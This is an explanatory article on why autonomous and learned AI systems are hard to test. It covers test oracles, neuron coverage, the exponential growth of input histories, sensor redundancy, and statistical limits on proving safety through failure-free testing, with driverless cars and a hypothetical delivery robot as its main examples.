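# How autonomy and the number of inputs affect the testability of AI-enabled systems

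## What makes a system easy or hard to test

Engineers test a system by putting it in chosen conditions, observing what it does and comparing that with what it should have done. Testability is how easily tests can reveal a system's faults, and it depends on how well testers can do each of these things. It is hard to achieve in many AI-enabled systems. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) defines these broadly as computer systems that use AI techniques for work such as analysing images, processing language or controlling a vehicle.

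An anti-lock brake is much easier to test than a driverless car. The brake releases and reapplies when a wheel is about to lock. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a 2018 paper from the US Institute for Defense Analyses, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues treat this decision as simple thresholding, which means checking whether a reading from one well-understood sensor crosses a set value. A driverless car combines camera images and radar returns with its own speed, location and orientation to build an internal model of the road, then works out several possible actions and picks one.

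Autonomy is the extent to which a system selects and carries out actions without a person deciding or approving them. The brake and the car both have some autonomy because they act without the driver's approval, but the car has far more. An input channel is a separate source of information that can change what a system does. The brake, in this simplified form, has one input channel, and the car has many. Some of the car's parts are also learned components, meaning that their behaviour comes from training on data and not from written rules. The part that classifies a patch of pixels as a cyclist or something else is usually a learned component.

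A system's behaviour space is the set of all combinations of inputs, internal states and action sequences it can pass through in use. The brake's behaviour space is small enough for an engineer to sketch on a sheet of paper. Sparrow and colleagues judge that a highly autonomous system's is too large to test even a representative sample of it, because current inputs, memory contents, missions and possible actions multiply together. They expect ordinary cars to shift gradually from the first kind of system to the second as makers add sensors and hand more of the steering, acceleration and braking to software. At some point in that shift, exhaustive testing stops being feasible, though they do not say where.

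### Three things a tester needs

Software engineers have argued over the meaning of testability for decades. Garousi, Felderer and Kılıçaslan (2018), in *A survey on software testability*, went through 208 papers and found the definitions split about evenly between two ideas: how easy it is to run tests, and how likely the tests are to expose a fault. The two can come apart. A simulator may run a million drives overnight and never produce the one that matters. A definition from the survey turns the second idea into a probability:

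testability = P(the oracle rejects the output, given that the program has a fault),

where the test input comes from a specified distribution and the oracle is whatever judges the result. Behind the formula stand three practical needs. Somebody has to bring the input about, see what the system did with it, and know that the result was wrong.

**Controllability** is the ability to set the conditions of a test. The term comes from Rudolf Kalman's control theory, where it means being able to steer a system into any desired state by choosing its inputs. According to *How Testable is Business Software?* (2020), Roy Freedman extended the term to software. An engineer can control the brake's input on a test bench by replacing the sensor with a signal generator and sweeping the reading slowly through the threshold as many times as she likes.

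Testers have no such control over the car. Its state depends on the light, the weather, what other drivers do and what its software has retained from the last few seconds, and every move it makes changes what it senses next. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries about how they test driving systems. Simulation gives these teams much of the control they lack on the road, but they find shadows, lighting and sensor behaviour costly or difficult to reproduce. One tester at a large Chinese manufacturer described critical failures that occur only occasionally and are hard to reproduce under identical conditions. Those conditions can be identical only in the respects the team was able to set. None of the nine practitioners had a general remedy.

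**Observability** is the ability to see what happened inside a system. The brake system makes one comparison between reading its sensor and commanding the brake, so a log of the reading and the command shows everything. The car makes a chain of decisions between the two, about what is out there, what it will do next, and how to respond. In 2018 a test car developed by Uber struck and killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road at night. Sparrow and colleagues, writing before the investigators had finished, gave several explanations that fitted the same outward behaviour. The car might have classified the pedestrian as something harmless, such as a plastic bag. It might have misjudged her position relative to the road, or predicted that she would be clear of it in time. Or it might have detected the danger correctly but left the braking to the safety driver, because its designers knew how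 often such alarms were false.

Each explanation calls for a different repair, and a tester cannot tell which is right by watching the car from outside. The tester needs a record of the car's internal model in a form that a person can compare with the actual road, but that model seldom resembles a person's. Getting the record also takes work. Song and colleagues interviewed practitioners who fit test vehicles with special equipment to access internal signals, and one practitioner had trouble getting complete logs from vehicles in other regions.

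The third need is a **test oracle**, a means of judging whether an observed behaviour was correct. The brake's oracle is its specification, which states what it must do on either side of the threshold. Nobody has written such a specification for every street scene. The problem is older than machine learning. Elaine Weyuker wrote about "non-testable" programs in 1982 and, as *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) explains, discussed a substitute called a pseudo-oracle, in which the tester runs several programs that satisfy the same specification on the same input and treats disagreement as a sign of error.

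In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) applied this to neural networks. Their tool alters an input until networks built for the same task disagree about it. In one case, a steering network correctly turned left on a road image but turned right, into the guard rail, on a slightly darker copy. The method's main advantage is that it needs no human to label the images. However, networks can agree and still be wrong. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, so comparing them would not reveal those failures.

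A crash during a test does not always show a fault in the driving system. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, found that most methods for generating critical driving tests do not account for what the vehicle is able to do, so it is rejected for failing in situations it could not have handled. For example, if a pedestrian steps out two metres in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h, no driving system could stop the car in time.

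Testing is harder when a system can behave as designed and still do something most people would consider a failure. Teslas on Autopilot twice ran into stationary fire engines at 60 mph. The car's radar gave many false alarms for stationary objects, so the designers had the system ignore such objects and left the driver to avoid them. Sparrow and colleagues think the system probably behaved as intended. A test oracle based on the design would pass that behaviour.

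Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that it does what its users need under real conditions. Assurance is the wider task of building a justified case, from tests and other evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Autonomous systems can be difficult even to verify, because their specifications may be too poor to check against. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, subjective or untestable.

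### Coverage, and what it misses in a neural network

When testers cannot try everything, they can measure coverage, the share of a defined set of conditions that their tests exercise. Its value depends on the set chosen. For ordinary software, coverage is usually the share of the code's statements or branches that the tests have run. The brake's rule has two branches, so one reading on each side of the threshold covers both. Those two tests are quite informative because the program handles every reading on the same side alike, though a careful tester also adds readings at the threshold itself. An untested branch is a definite gap, but even full coverage does not prove a program correct.

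This reasoning does not hold for neural networks. A neural network consists of many small units called neurons, each of which multiplies its inputs by numerical weights, adds them up and passes the result on. The same few lines of code do this for every neuron and every input. Training changes the weights but not the code, so a network that recognises pedestrians and one that misses them can run the same code. Pei and colleagues found that, in most of the networks they tested, a single randomly chosen input ran all of the code but activated fewer than a tenth of the neurons.

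They proposed counting neurons instead. Neuron coverage is

(neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input) ÷ (all neurons).

Neuron coverage does vary with the input, but it soon proved too easy to satisfy. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports full neuron coverage of a small digit-reading network from just two test images. Testers also can't infer from an active neuron what they can infer from an executed branch. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) points out that testers of ordinary code assume that inputs which exercise the same part of a program are alike. Adversarial inputs break that assumption, because they contain changes that are too small for a person to notice but still flip the network's answer.

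Researchers have since devised subtler measures, which look at combinations of neurons or at how their outputs vary together. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested both old and new measures on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The measures registered variety fairly well, with coverage tracking the spread of the test inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and their balance across categories in 30. But inputs that made the model err raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with meaningless noise added, which suggests that the measures respond to novelty and hardly at all to error. The models included GPT-2 and others that are small by present standards, but the result gives no reason to expect the measures to work better on larger models, where they also take more computation.

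The alternative is to measure coverage of situations, or of combinations of input values, rather than of the network's internals. This requires specifying which situations count. For vehicles, the operational design domain does this by setting out the conditions under which a system is meant to work, such as road types, speeds and weather. If a car is restricted to dry motorways in daylight, its testers don't need to cover snow. The concept is now entering regulation. A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft rules, as summarised in the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), require manufacturers to describe the domain.

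Even a bounded set of operating conditions, such as "urban streets in light rain," contains an unlimited number of scenes. The National Academies note that data on rare events are extremely hard to gather, and that events that have not yet happened can be studied only in simulation. The practitioners in the study by Song and colleagues keep adding scenarios from road data and generated cases to their test collections, but they reported no established method for telling when a collection is large enough.

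### Autonomy is not the same thing as AI

People often use "autonomy" and "AI" interchangeably, which makes it harder to see where a testing problem comes from. The Department of Defense guidebook treats autonomy as the delegation of a task to a machine and AI as one means of carrying it out. The department's definition of an autonomous weapon system is consistent with this distinction because it does not mention learning. It requires that the system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", so a weapon that ran entirely on hand-written rules would meet it. Conversely, a learned classifier that marks possible vehicles in surveillance footage for an analyst to check may contain millions of trained weights but have almost no autonomy.

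A learned component is harder to test because it has no written rules that a tester could read and check branch by branch. Autonomy adds a different difficulty by removing the person who would have caught the error. An analyst can dismiss a silly detection, but a system that acts on its own detections has nobody to do so. Sparrow and colleagues observe that tests must then deal explicitly with failures that human training and common sense used to prevent. Driverless cars are autonomous and have learned components, which is one reason they appear so often in the research on testing.

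The best-known scale of autonomy, for road vehicles, comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It runs from Level 0, no driving automation, to Level 5, full automation. Up to Level 2, a human driver must watch the road. At Level 3, the system does all the driving, but a person must stand ready to take over. A Level 4 system handles its own failures within its operational design domain, for instance by stopping safely. A Level 5 system has no such limit on where it can drive.

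The SAE levels describe how driving tasks are meant to be divided between the human and the system. A driver who stops watching the road under adaptive cruise control still counts as the driver. SAE International also leaves automatic emergency braking and electronic stability control off the scale because they act only briefly, and the same reasoning would exclude anti-lock brakes. The levels do not measure how hard a system is to test. They are a poor guide to the size of the behaviour space and do not indicate whether the developers kept usable logs. A Level 4 shuttle that follows one fixed route at walking pace may face far fewer situations than a Level 2 assistant that drivers can switch on along any motorway on a continent.

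Finding out how fast the testing burden grows therefore takes counting and measurement. The number of possible combinations multiplies with every input channel and every decision, but this would cause testers little trouble if most faults depended on only one or two factors at a time.

An additional input may not always make testing harder. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that brakes badly on ice because it relies only on feedback from its wheels. A temperature reading might fix the fault. It would also add a dimension to the behaviour space, but it would give the tester a second signal against which to check the first. Testers would need to find out empirically whether the gain outweighs the added cases, and the answer may differ between systems.

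Analysis can sometimes stand in for exhaustive testing. Armed forces deploy systems that contain explosives based on analyses that put the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million, or one in ten million, which no affordable number of trials could confirm. But people understand in detail how those devices work. It is still disputed how much of that confidence can carry over to a machine that learned its rules from data and chooses its own actions.

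## Counting the cases: how inputs and decisions multiply

Consider a delivery robot that travels along pavements. It has six input channels: the distance to the nearest obstacle, the obstacle's speed, the light level, the charge in its battery, the battery's temperature and the latest instruction from a dispatcher. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each channel can take five values, such as five distance bands or five kinds of instruction. The distance alone gives a tester five cases. Each distance can occur with any of five obstacle speeds, which makes 25 cases, and each of those with any of five light levels, which makes 125. All six channels together give 15,625. In general, k channels with v values each have

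v^k

combinations of inputs. A tester who ran one case a minute, day and night, would get through the robot's 15,625 in about eleven days.

That covers a single decision. The robot makes one decision after another, and what it does now can depend on what it sensed earlier. It may remember a pedestrian who has since stepped behind a parked van, and its previous moves have put it where it is. The tester therefore has to consider sequences of inputs. Any of the 15,625 combinations might follow any other, so over T decisions there are up to

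(v^k)^T = v^(kT)

input histories. Three decisions give 5^18, or about 3.8 trillion. At one history per second, testing them all would take about 121,000 years.

Autonomy affects the formula through T. If a person approves each move, they can stop a bad sequence early. The longer the robot runs unchecked, the longer the sequences in which a fault can develop.

Adding a seventh channel, a rain sensor with five values, raises the number of cases for one decision fivefold, to 78,125. The number for three decisions rises 125-fold, to about 477 trillion, because the rain reading can differ at each decision. A fourth decision would multiply the number of histories by 15,625 with six channels and by 78,125 with seven. Inputs and autonomy therefore compound each other, since an added channel creates more cases to test when the robot makes more decisions in a run, and vice versa.

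Researchers who study planning under uncertainty face the same two kinds of growth. They often model the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which an agent must act without seeing the full state of the world. *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (2011) distinguishes a "curse of dimensionality", which comes from the number of states, from a "curse of history", which comes from the number of possible sequences of actions and observations. The two often act independently. Planning over a long horizon can become very hard even with only a few states, while a problem with many physical states may have few histories that matter. These results describe how hard it is to choose good actions, not to test them, but testers face the same kind of histories.

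### What the formula leaves out

The number of values, v, is partly the tester's choice. A real distance sensor returns a continuous reading, which the tester has to divide into bands. Using ten bands per channel instead of five raises the number of cases for three decisions from 3.8 trillion to a million trillion. Even then, the tests might miss a fault that occurs only in a narrow range within one band.

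The formula also holds only if every test starts from the same internal state. A robot that begins with an outdated map may respond differently to identical inputs, so the count must also be multiplied by the number of possible starting states. Timing matters too, because an instruction that arrives while the robot is switching modes may have an effect that it would not have a second later. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) varies both factors in tests of small drones. Its tool, SaFUZZ, generates tests by combining the flight controller's mode, the state of the application that commands the drone, environmental conditions, an injected action such as a mode change, and the delay before that action. Two tests can therefore differ only in when the command arrives.

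Other agents add more channels. If n robots share a pavement and each has k channels, the exponent becomes nkT. Two of the delivery robots have about 244 million joint input combinations for a single decision. Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, describe the same growth in a network of satellites that search for targets together. Each satellite has local factors, such as its sensors and software, and the network has global ones, such as the satellites' positions, the links between them and the presence of an adversary. The number of possible tests grows exponentially with the number of agents, although a global factor such as a storm is counted only once.

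In its 2025 guidebook, the US Department of Defense estimates that the conditions and scenarios an autonomous system may meet "could easily be in the range of billions to trillions of combinations". It shows no calculation, but the range is easy to reproduce. The guidebook lists about 25 factors under weather, terrain and background clutter alone, from sun angle to wildlife. Three values for each would give about 850 billion combinations, before counting enemy actions, teammates or the order of events. The estimate is credible as a count of possible situations, but it does not indicate how many of the differences between them would change what the system does.

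### The argument that exhaustive testing becomes impossible

Sparrow and colleagues based their 2018 argument on this kind of growth, which they call state-space explosion. Smart cruise control and hands-free parallel parking, like anti-lock brakes, have few enough dimensions to test by ordinary methods. Programmes that add only this much autonomy to an existing vehicle may never face the problem. Sparrow and colleagues consider exhaustive testing impossible for systems as autonomous as a driverless car.

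That conclusion depends on whether testers can infer untested behaviour, as well as on the number of cases. A digital kitchen scale may have thousands of possible readings, yet nobody tests them all, because testers can infer its behaviour at 250 grams from its behaviour at 200 and 300. Sparrow and colleagues argue that the responses of advanced autonomous systems are so nonlinear that testers can't infer what happens between the points they have tried. They therefore doubt that design of experiments, in which engineers test a chosen set of conditions and fit a statistical model to estimate the rest, will guarantee adequate coverage. They also reject random sampling, because nobody knows how often each situation will arise in use.

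Nonlinearity must vary from system to system, and the paper offers no measurements of it. The premise of nonlinearity is easiest to believe for learned components, such as the steering network that turned into a guard rail when the image was slightly darker. It is less convincing for a planner that follows written rules, however many inputs it has.

Sparrow and colleagues expect the number of cases to grow fastest where people and machines share the work of perceiving, reasoning and choosing actions. A human supervisor may be alert, distracted or overconfident, and either the supervisor or the machine may be in control. Those six combinations alone would multiply the robot's count by 6 for one decision and by 216 for three. Trust also changes with experience, so the same supervisor may react differently after a month of uneventful trips. Person and machine can also fail together when neither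 makes a mistake, for example if each picks a different good way round an obstacle.

This expectation is based on how such teams work, not on measurements. If it is right, testing does not get steadily harder as autonomy increases. A fully autonomous system may have fewer combinations to test than one that shares control with a supervisor, because testers no longer have to count the supervisor's states. However, the supervisor can no longer correct the system's mistakes.

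### Finding where a failure began

The paper's argument is about both the growth in the number of cases and the difficulty of diagnosing errors. As the Uber crash illustrated, the same bad behaviour can come from an error in perception, reasoning or the selection of an action.

Sparrow and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a Doppler radar, which detects moving objects by the change they cause in the frequency of the returning signal. Fast targets stand out from the background, so if the radar misses them, it is broken and engineers can repair it. A more sensitive setting would catch more slow targets but would also cause more false alarms from objects moving in the wind, so engineers must choose which error they prefer. A stationary target may look the same as its background, and then no adjustment will help. Radar engineers know which of these situations they are in because they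 understand the physics. For many autonomous systems, nobody has a theory that separates easy problems from hard ones, so a tester who sees a missed detection may not know whether to ask for a repair, accept a compromise or restrict the system's use.

The paper then adds a display that alerts a human operator to threats. Suppose the operator fails to respond to one. The radar may not have detected it. The software may have misclassified it, decided that no alert was necessary or chosen a poor way of giving the alert. Or the alert may have worked and the operator overlooked it. Each of the software failures could in turn result from a coding error, an unsuitable algorithm or unrepresentative training data.

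As with the Uber car, testers need internal records to tell these explanations apart. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, list such instrumentation first among ten testing challenges and judge that without it diagnosis will be "slow at best and impossible at worst". A complete record of a system's internal state is usually too complex for anyone to understand, but a small selection may omit the cause.

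A tester who knows only that the delivery robot hit a bin has learned about one history among 3.8 trillion. If she also diagnoses the cause, that the robot misjudges distances in dim light, she can predict which other cases will fail and concentrate on those.

### How far testers can cut the count

The formula soon gives impractically large numbers. A robot that decides ten times a second makes 600 decisions in a minute, and 5^3600 has more than 2,500 digits. Nobody needs that many tests, because v^(kT) is an upper bound that treats every combination as possible and as different from all the others. Testers who know something about how the system is built can use far fewer.

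The number of test cases falls most when parts of the system do not affect each other. Suppose one part of the robot avoids obstacles, using only the obstacle's distance, its speed and the light level, while another decides when to return to base, using only the battery readings and the dispatcher's instruction. Each part has 125 input combinations. If the two parts are independent, the tester can add these figures instead of multiplying them, so 250 cases replace 15,625. For three decisions, about 3.9 million histories replace 3.8 trillion. Decisions made at different times can sometimes be tested separately too. If the robot's decision rule uses only the current readings, testing that rule takes 15,625 cases however long the robot runs, although testing where a series of moves leads is a separate task.

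The parts are not independent if they share anything that matters. A weak battery might lengthen the robot's stopping distance, or an instruction to return to base might make it turn round in front of a pedestrian. Lanus and colleagues give the example of off-the-shelf control software that does not expect the range of values a particular satellite sensor produces. The sensor and the software may each pass their own tests but crash when connected. Lanus and colleagues therefore recommend testing at every level of assembly, treating each system that passes as a component of the next. The Department of Defense guidebook also warns that subsystems may appear to perform well separately but prove ineffective or inconsistent together.

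*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies two assumptions behind part-by-part testing. A component must behave in the assembled system much as it did alone, and engineers must be able to work out the behaviour of the whole from the components and their specified interactions. Both assumptions weaken when the components are AI agents that write messages to one another, because no specification fixes in advance what one agent will send another. In one of the paper's scenarios, three agents plan supplies, strikes and surveillance for the same operation. Each plan is valid by itself, but the plans are based on different positions for the same forces, so a tester who checks them one at a time will miss the conflict.

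Some decomposition is possible even within a single function, provided that the tester can see inside it. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, discuss automatic emergency braking that brakes when it should not. The system must first predict a collision that is not going to happen, then decide to act on the prediction:

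rate of false braking = rate of false predictions × probability that a false prediction leads to braking.

False predictions may be much more common than false braking, so engineers can measure their rate sooner. They still need to estimate the probability on the right, which takes more data. Recordings from an older vehicle could provide that data, but only if engineers can show that the new system makes similar false predictions on them. The method also requires access to the predictions, which an outside tester may not have.

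Physical constraints rule out other cases. The robot's battery charge and temperature will normally stay in the same bands over three decisions taken within a second. If the tester holds both constant during each sequence, the number of histories falls from 3.8 trillion to about 6.1 billion. This reduction is only valid for a robot without faults. A broken temperature sensor can report freezing and then boiling in consecutive readings, and a tester who excludes physically impossible readings won't see how the robot handles them.

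Testers can also reduce the number of cases by grouping equivalent inputs. If a written rule sends the robot home whenever its charge falls below 20%, all readings below 20% have the same effect, and so do all readings of 20% or more. In equivalence partitioning, testers divide the inputs into classes whose members the system should treat alike and try one member of each, usually with extra tests at the boundaries. If every channel's readings fell into two classes, the robot would have 64 cases for one decision and 262,144 for three.

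This method works only if the cases in each class are similar enough for one to represent the rest. Richard and colleagues imagine a planning agent that proposes two transfers of military units. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit protecting the main force an hour before that force advances. A tester who puts both in the class "unit reassignments" and samples one may miss the dangerous proposal. The tester can read the class boundaries from a written rule but has to guess them for a learned component.

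Computer scientists have long automated such savings in model checkers, which are programs that explore every reachable state of a model of a system. Model checkers face the same exponential growth as components are added, and *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) describes how much the main remedies help. Symmetry reduction treats states as the same if they differ only in which of several identical components is doing what. When every component can communicate with every other, this reduces the number of states to check by up to a factorial factor, which is 3.6 million for ten components. If the same ten components form a ring, the reduction is only about tenfold, and if they all differ there is none. Another remedy skips alternative orderings of events when the order makes no difference, but what remains to be checked still typically grows exponentially with the number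 of components running at once.

A fleet of identical delivery robots would have a good deal of symmetry on its first day. Once each robot has stored its own record of the streets it has travelled, swapping two of them could then change the fleet's behaviour.

Testers could also drop histories that don't affect later choices. *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (2026) shows that the benefit of reasoning about every possible observation varies greatly between situations, and its planning algorithm branches on observations only where doing so is useful. To use this idea, testers would need to know which observations don't affect the system's decisions. They can read that from written rules, but not easily from a trained network.

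### When an extra sensor helps

An added sensor can make a system's behaviour more predictable if it measures something the system already measures, even though every added channel adds cases to test under the formula. *Modeling and Measuring Redundancy in Multisource Multimodal Data for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that overlapping sources let a vehicle check one reading against another and keep operating when a sensor fails.

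Suppose the delivery robot gets a second distance sensor instead of the rain sensor. A written rule compares the two readings and passes on the shorter distance. The tester can check that rule with 25 pairs of readings. The rest of the robot still receives one distance, so it still has 15,625 cases. The total is 15,650, whereas the formula for seven channels gives 78,125.

Learned sensor fusion can remove this saving. If a single network processes all seven channels, it may learn to rely on one distance sensor in daylight and the other at night, or to combine them in a way nobody has described. Its response to any reading may depend on all the others, and there is no separate comparison step to test with 25 pairs. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, conclude that a perception system in which one network fuses all the sensors can only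 be tested directly, as a whole. Their alternative gives each sensor its own network and combines the results afterwards.

Separate networks may also make testing easier, because the system may need only one of these channels to be right. ISO 21448, an automotive standard for hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, therefore allows manufacturers to set easier test targets for each channel. Betschinske and colleagues stress that the channels must not share ways of failing, and that testers need detailed knowledge of the system's internals to check this. They add that a fully independent second channel is seldom economical for something as complex as emergency braking, so the method mostly suits smaller subfunctions.

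Gottschalk and colleagues worked out how much depends on independence. If two networks each fail with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the chance that both fail together is approximately

ρp + p².

If each network's failure probability p is one in 10,000 and the failures are uncorrelated, both networks fail together once in 100 million cases. A correlation of 0.01 raises this to about one in a million. A correlation of 0.25 raises it to about one in 40,000, which is still a quarter of the failure rate of a single network. In the paper's most favourable calculation, two independent channels reduce the amount of test data by a factor of about 28,700, but a correlation of 0.01 limits the reduction to a factor of about 100.

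The measured correlations were much higher, between 0.57 and 0.74 for pairs of small networks that classified the same images of letters or everyday objects. Training the two networks on separate data lowered the correlation somewhat, but giving them different architectures made almost no difference. When five networks were each given handwritten digits from a different angle, the average correlation fell to about 0.25, which would reduce the required data by a factor of ten at most. These were simple tasks, and cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) differ from one another more than two views of a digit do, so networks that use them might be less correlated. Engineers would still have to prove that the correlation is low enough, which by the paper's calculation takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

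## How much failure-free testing a safety claim needs

A tester who cannot run every case can run the system under realistic conditions and count its failures. Suppose the makers of the delivery robot want to claim that it hits a pedestrian on fewer than one trip in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the robot would complete a single trip without hitting a pedestrian with probability 0.999, and n such trips in a row with probability 0.999^n. For 100 trips, that probability is about 90%, so 100 trips without a collision are very weak evidence for the claim. For 2,995 trips, it is just under 5%, so a robot with a true rate of one in 1,000 or higher would seldom complete that many without hitting a pedestrian.

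In general, if each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for n gives the zero-failure bound:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Statisticians call the result 95% confidence, which means that a system at or above the limit would fail at least once in 95 out of 100 tests of this length. The term is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the system is good enough.

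Raising the confidence to 99% increases n only to about 4.6/p. Making the failure limit ten times stricter takes ten times as many trials. If the system fails once during the test, the tester needs about 4.7/p trials in all to support the original claim.

### Deaths per mile

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied failure-free testing to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, treating each mile as a trial. Motor vehicle crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, so driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to support the claim that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet, then 55 vehicles, drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

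That claim needs the least testing, and it holds only if nobody dies during the test. Estimating the death rate takes many more miles because the precision of the estimate depends on the number of deaths observed. To get within 20% of the true rate with 95% confidence, analysts must observe (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At human drivers' death rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles.

Showing that the car is safer than human drivers is harder still when the difference is small. If its true death rate were 20% lower than theirs, 5 billion miles of driving would give only a 50% chance of a statistically significant result, and an 80% chance would take 11 billion miles. If the rate were 5% lower, an 80% chance would take 215 billion miles, which the hundred cars would need nearly 10,000 years to drive.

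| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human rate, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Injuries and crashes are common enough to study, but a car that has fewer minor collisions does not necessarily have fewer fatal ones. The death rate used as a benchmark also changes over time. In the US, it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to the 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock used, partly because of better vehicle design.

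Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove safety before release by test driving alone. Driverless fleets now have far more than 100 cars and collect miles faster, but they do so after release. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, draws a similar distinction for aircraft. Accident statistics show in retrospect that most large airliner types have been safe, but regulators have the harder job of telling, at certification, whether a new type will be an exception.

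### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation engineers met this problem decades earlier, because some equipment in civil aircraft must fail less than once in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA considered a somewhat stricter requirement: a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement runs for an average of ten billion hours before it fails. Observing one failure would take about 1.1 million years with one test unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units, and would give only a crude estimate of the failure rate.

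Developers usually find a fault, repair it and test again. A reliability growth model extrapolates from the improvement so far, but reaching the required reliability can still take impractically long. Butler and Finelli fitted one to a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 98% after one repair to 0.08% after six. If the trend continued and the program handled ten inputs a second, it would meet the requirement after 23 repairs. But finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years, because it would so rarely cause a failure.

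Testing takes much less time for systems that act rarely and that testers can run faster than real time. By the same calculation, a system that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if testers could feed it ten inputs a second. Flight controllers already handle ten or more inputs every second in normal use, so testers have little room to speed up their tests.

Cheaper computing has since made very long simulated tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, accept this but point out that the main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the test oracle are completely trustworthy. A billion simulated hours without a recorded failure are weak evidence of safety if the oracle would not have detected one. Requirements have also become stricter. Littlewood and Strigini note that the protection system of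 a proposed British nuclear reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for an earlier reactor, Sizewell B.

### What earlier evidence can add

Before testing a new system, an assessor may already know how carefully engineers built it, what they proved about its design and how similar systems performed. Bayesian statistics lets her combine this knowledge with the test results. She first expresses what she believes about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and then updates it as results come in.

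Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined how far this can go. Starting from a prior that favours no failure rate over any other, they showed that a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a probability of

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of running for another t hours. After 1,000 clean hours, it has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 and about one chance in 1,000 of surviving a million.

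In their example, an assessor would already have to believe the system had a 46% chance of surviving a million hours for those 1,000 hours to raise her estimate to 50%. Nearly all her final confidence would come from what she believed before the test.

A prior is more useful when the claim is less extreme. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reworks the figure of 275 million miles using conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only how confident she is that the car meets a certain goal, such as being 100 times safer than human drivers, and the method uses the least favourable prior consistent with that statement. She doesn't have to specify a whole distribution, which would probably include assumptions she could not defend.

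An assessor who is 90% confident that the car meets the goal starts with odds of 9 to 1. To reach 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, she must roughly double her odds through testing. Driving n miles without a death multiplies the odds by about e^(pn), where p is the human death rate per mile, so she needs 69 million miles. An assessor who starts at 10% confidence must multiply her odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles would multiply either assessor's odds by about 20.

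The saving depends on whether the assessor can justify starting at 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence might come from simple backup systems that bring the car to a safe stop without machine learning, since engineers can verify those by established methods. Starting at 90% would be much harder to justify for a car whose safety depended on one large network processing data from every sensor.

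Strong prior confidence does not guarantee a shorter test. No number of clean miles lets this assessor claim that the car is more than 100 times safer than human drivers, because nothing in her prior supports it. Deaths during the test can also greatly increase the miles required. In one comparison, Zhao and colleagues assume 43 deaths, about as many as a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would cause in 5 billion miles. Their method then requires 79 billion miles to support that death rate, even with the 90% prior confidence.

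### Sample size does not depend on the number of inputs

The zero-failure bound does not depend on the number of input channels. Adding a rain sensor raised the delivery robot's possible input histories over three decisions from about 3.8 trillion to 477 trillion, but the tester still needs 2,995 trips. Each trip either ends in a collision or does not, and p is the combined probability of all the histories that end in a collision. For the same reason, a pollster needs hardly any more people to survey a large country than to survey a city.

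This holds only if the testers draw their trips at random from the operational profile, the probability distribution of the situations a system meets in use. The trips must also be independent, and the robot must not change during testing.

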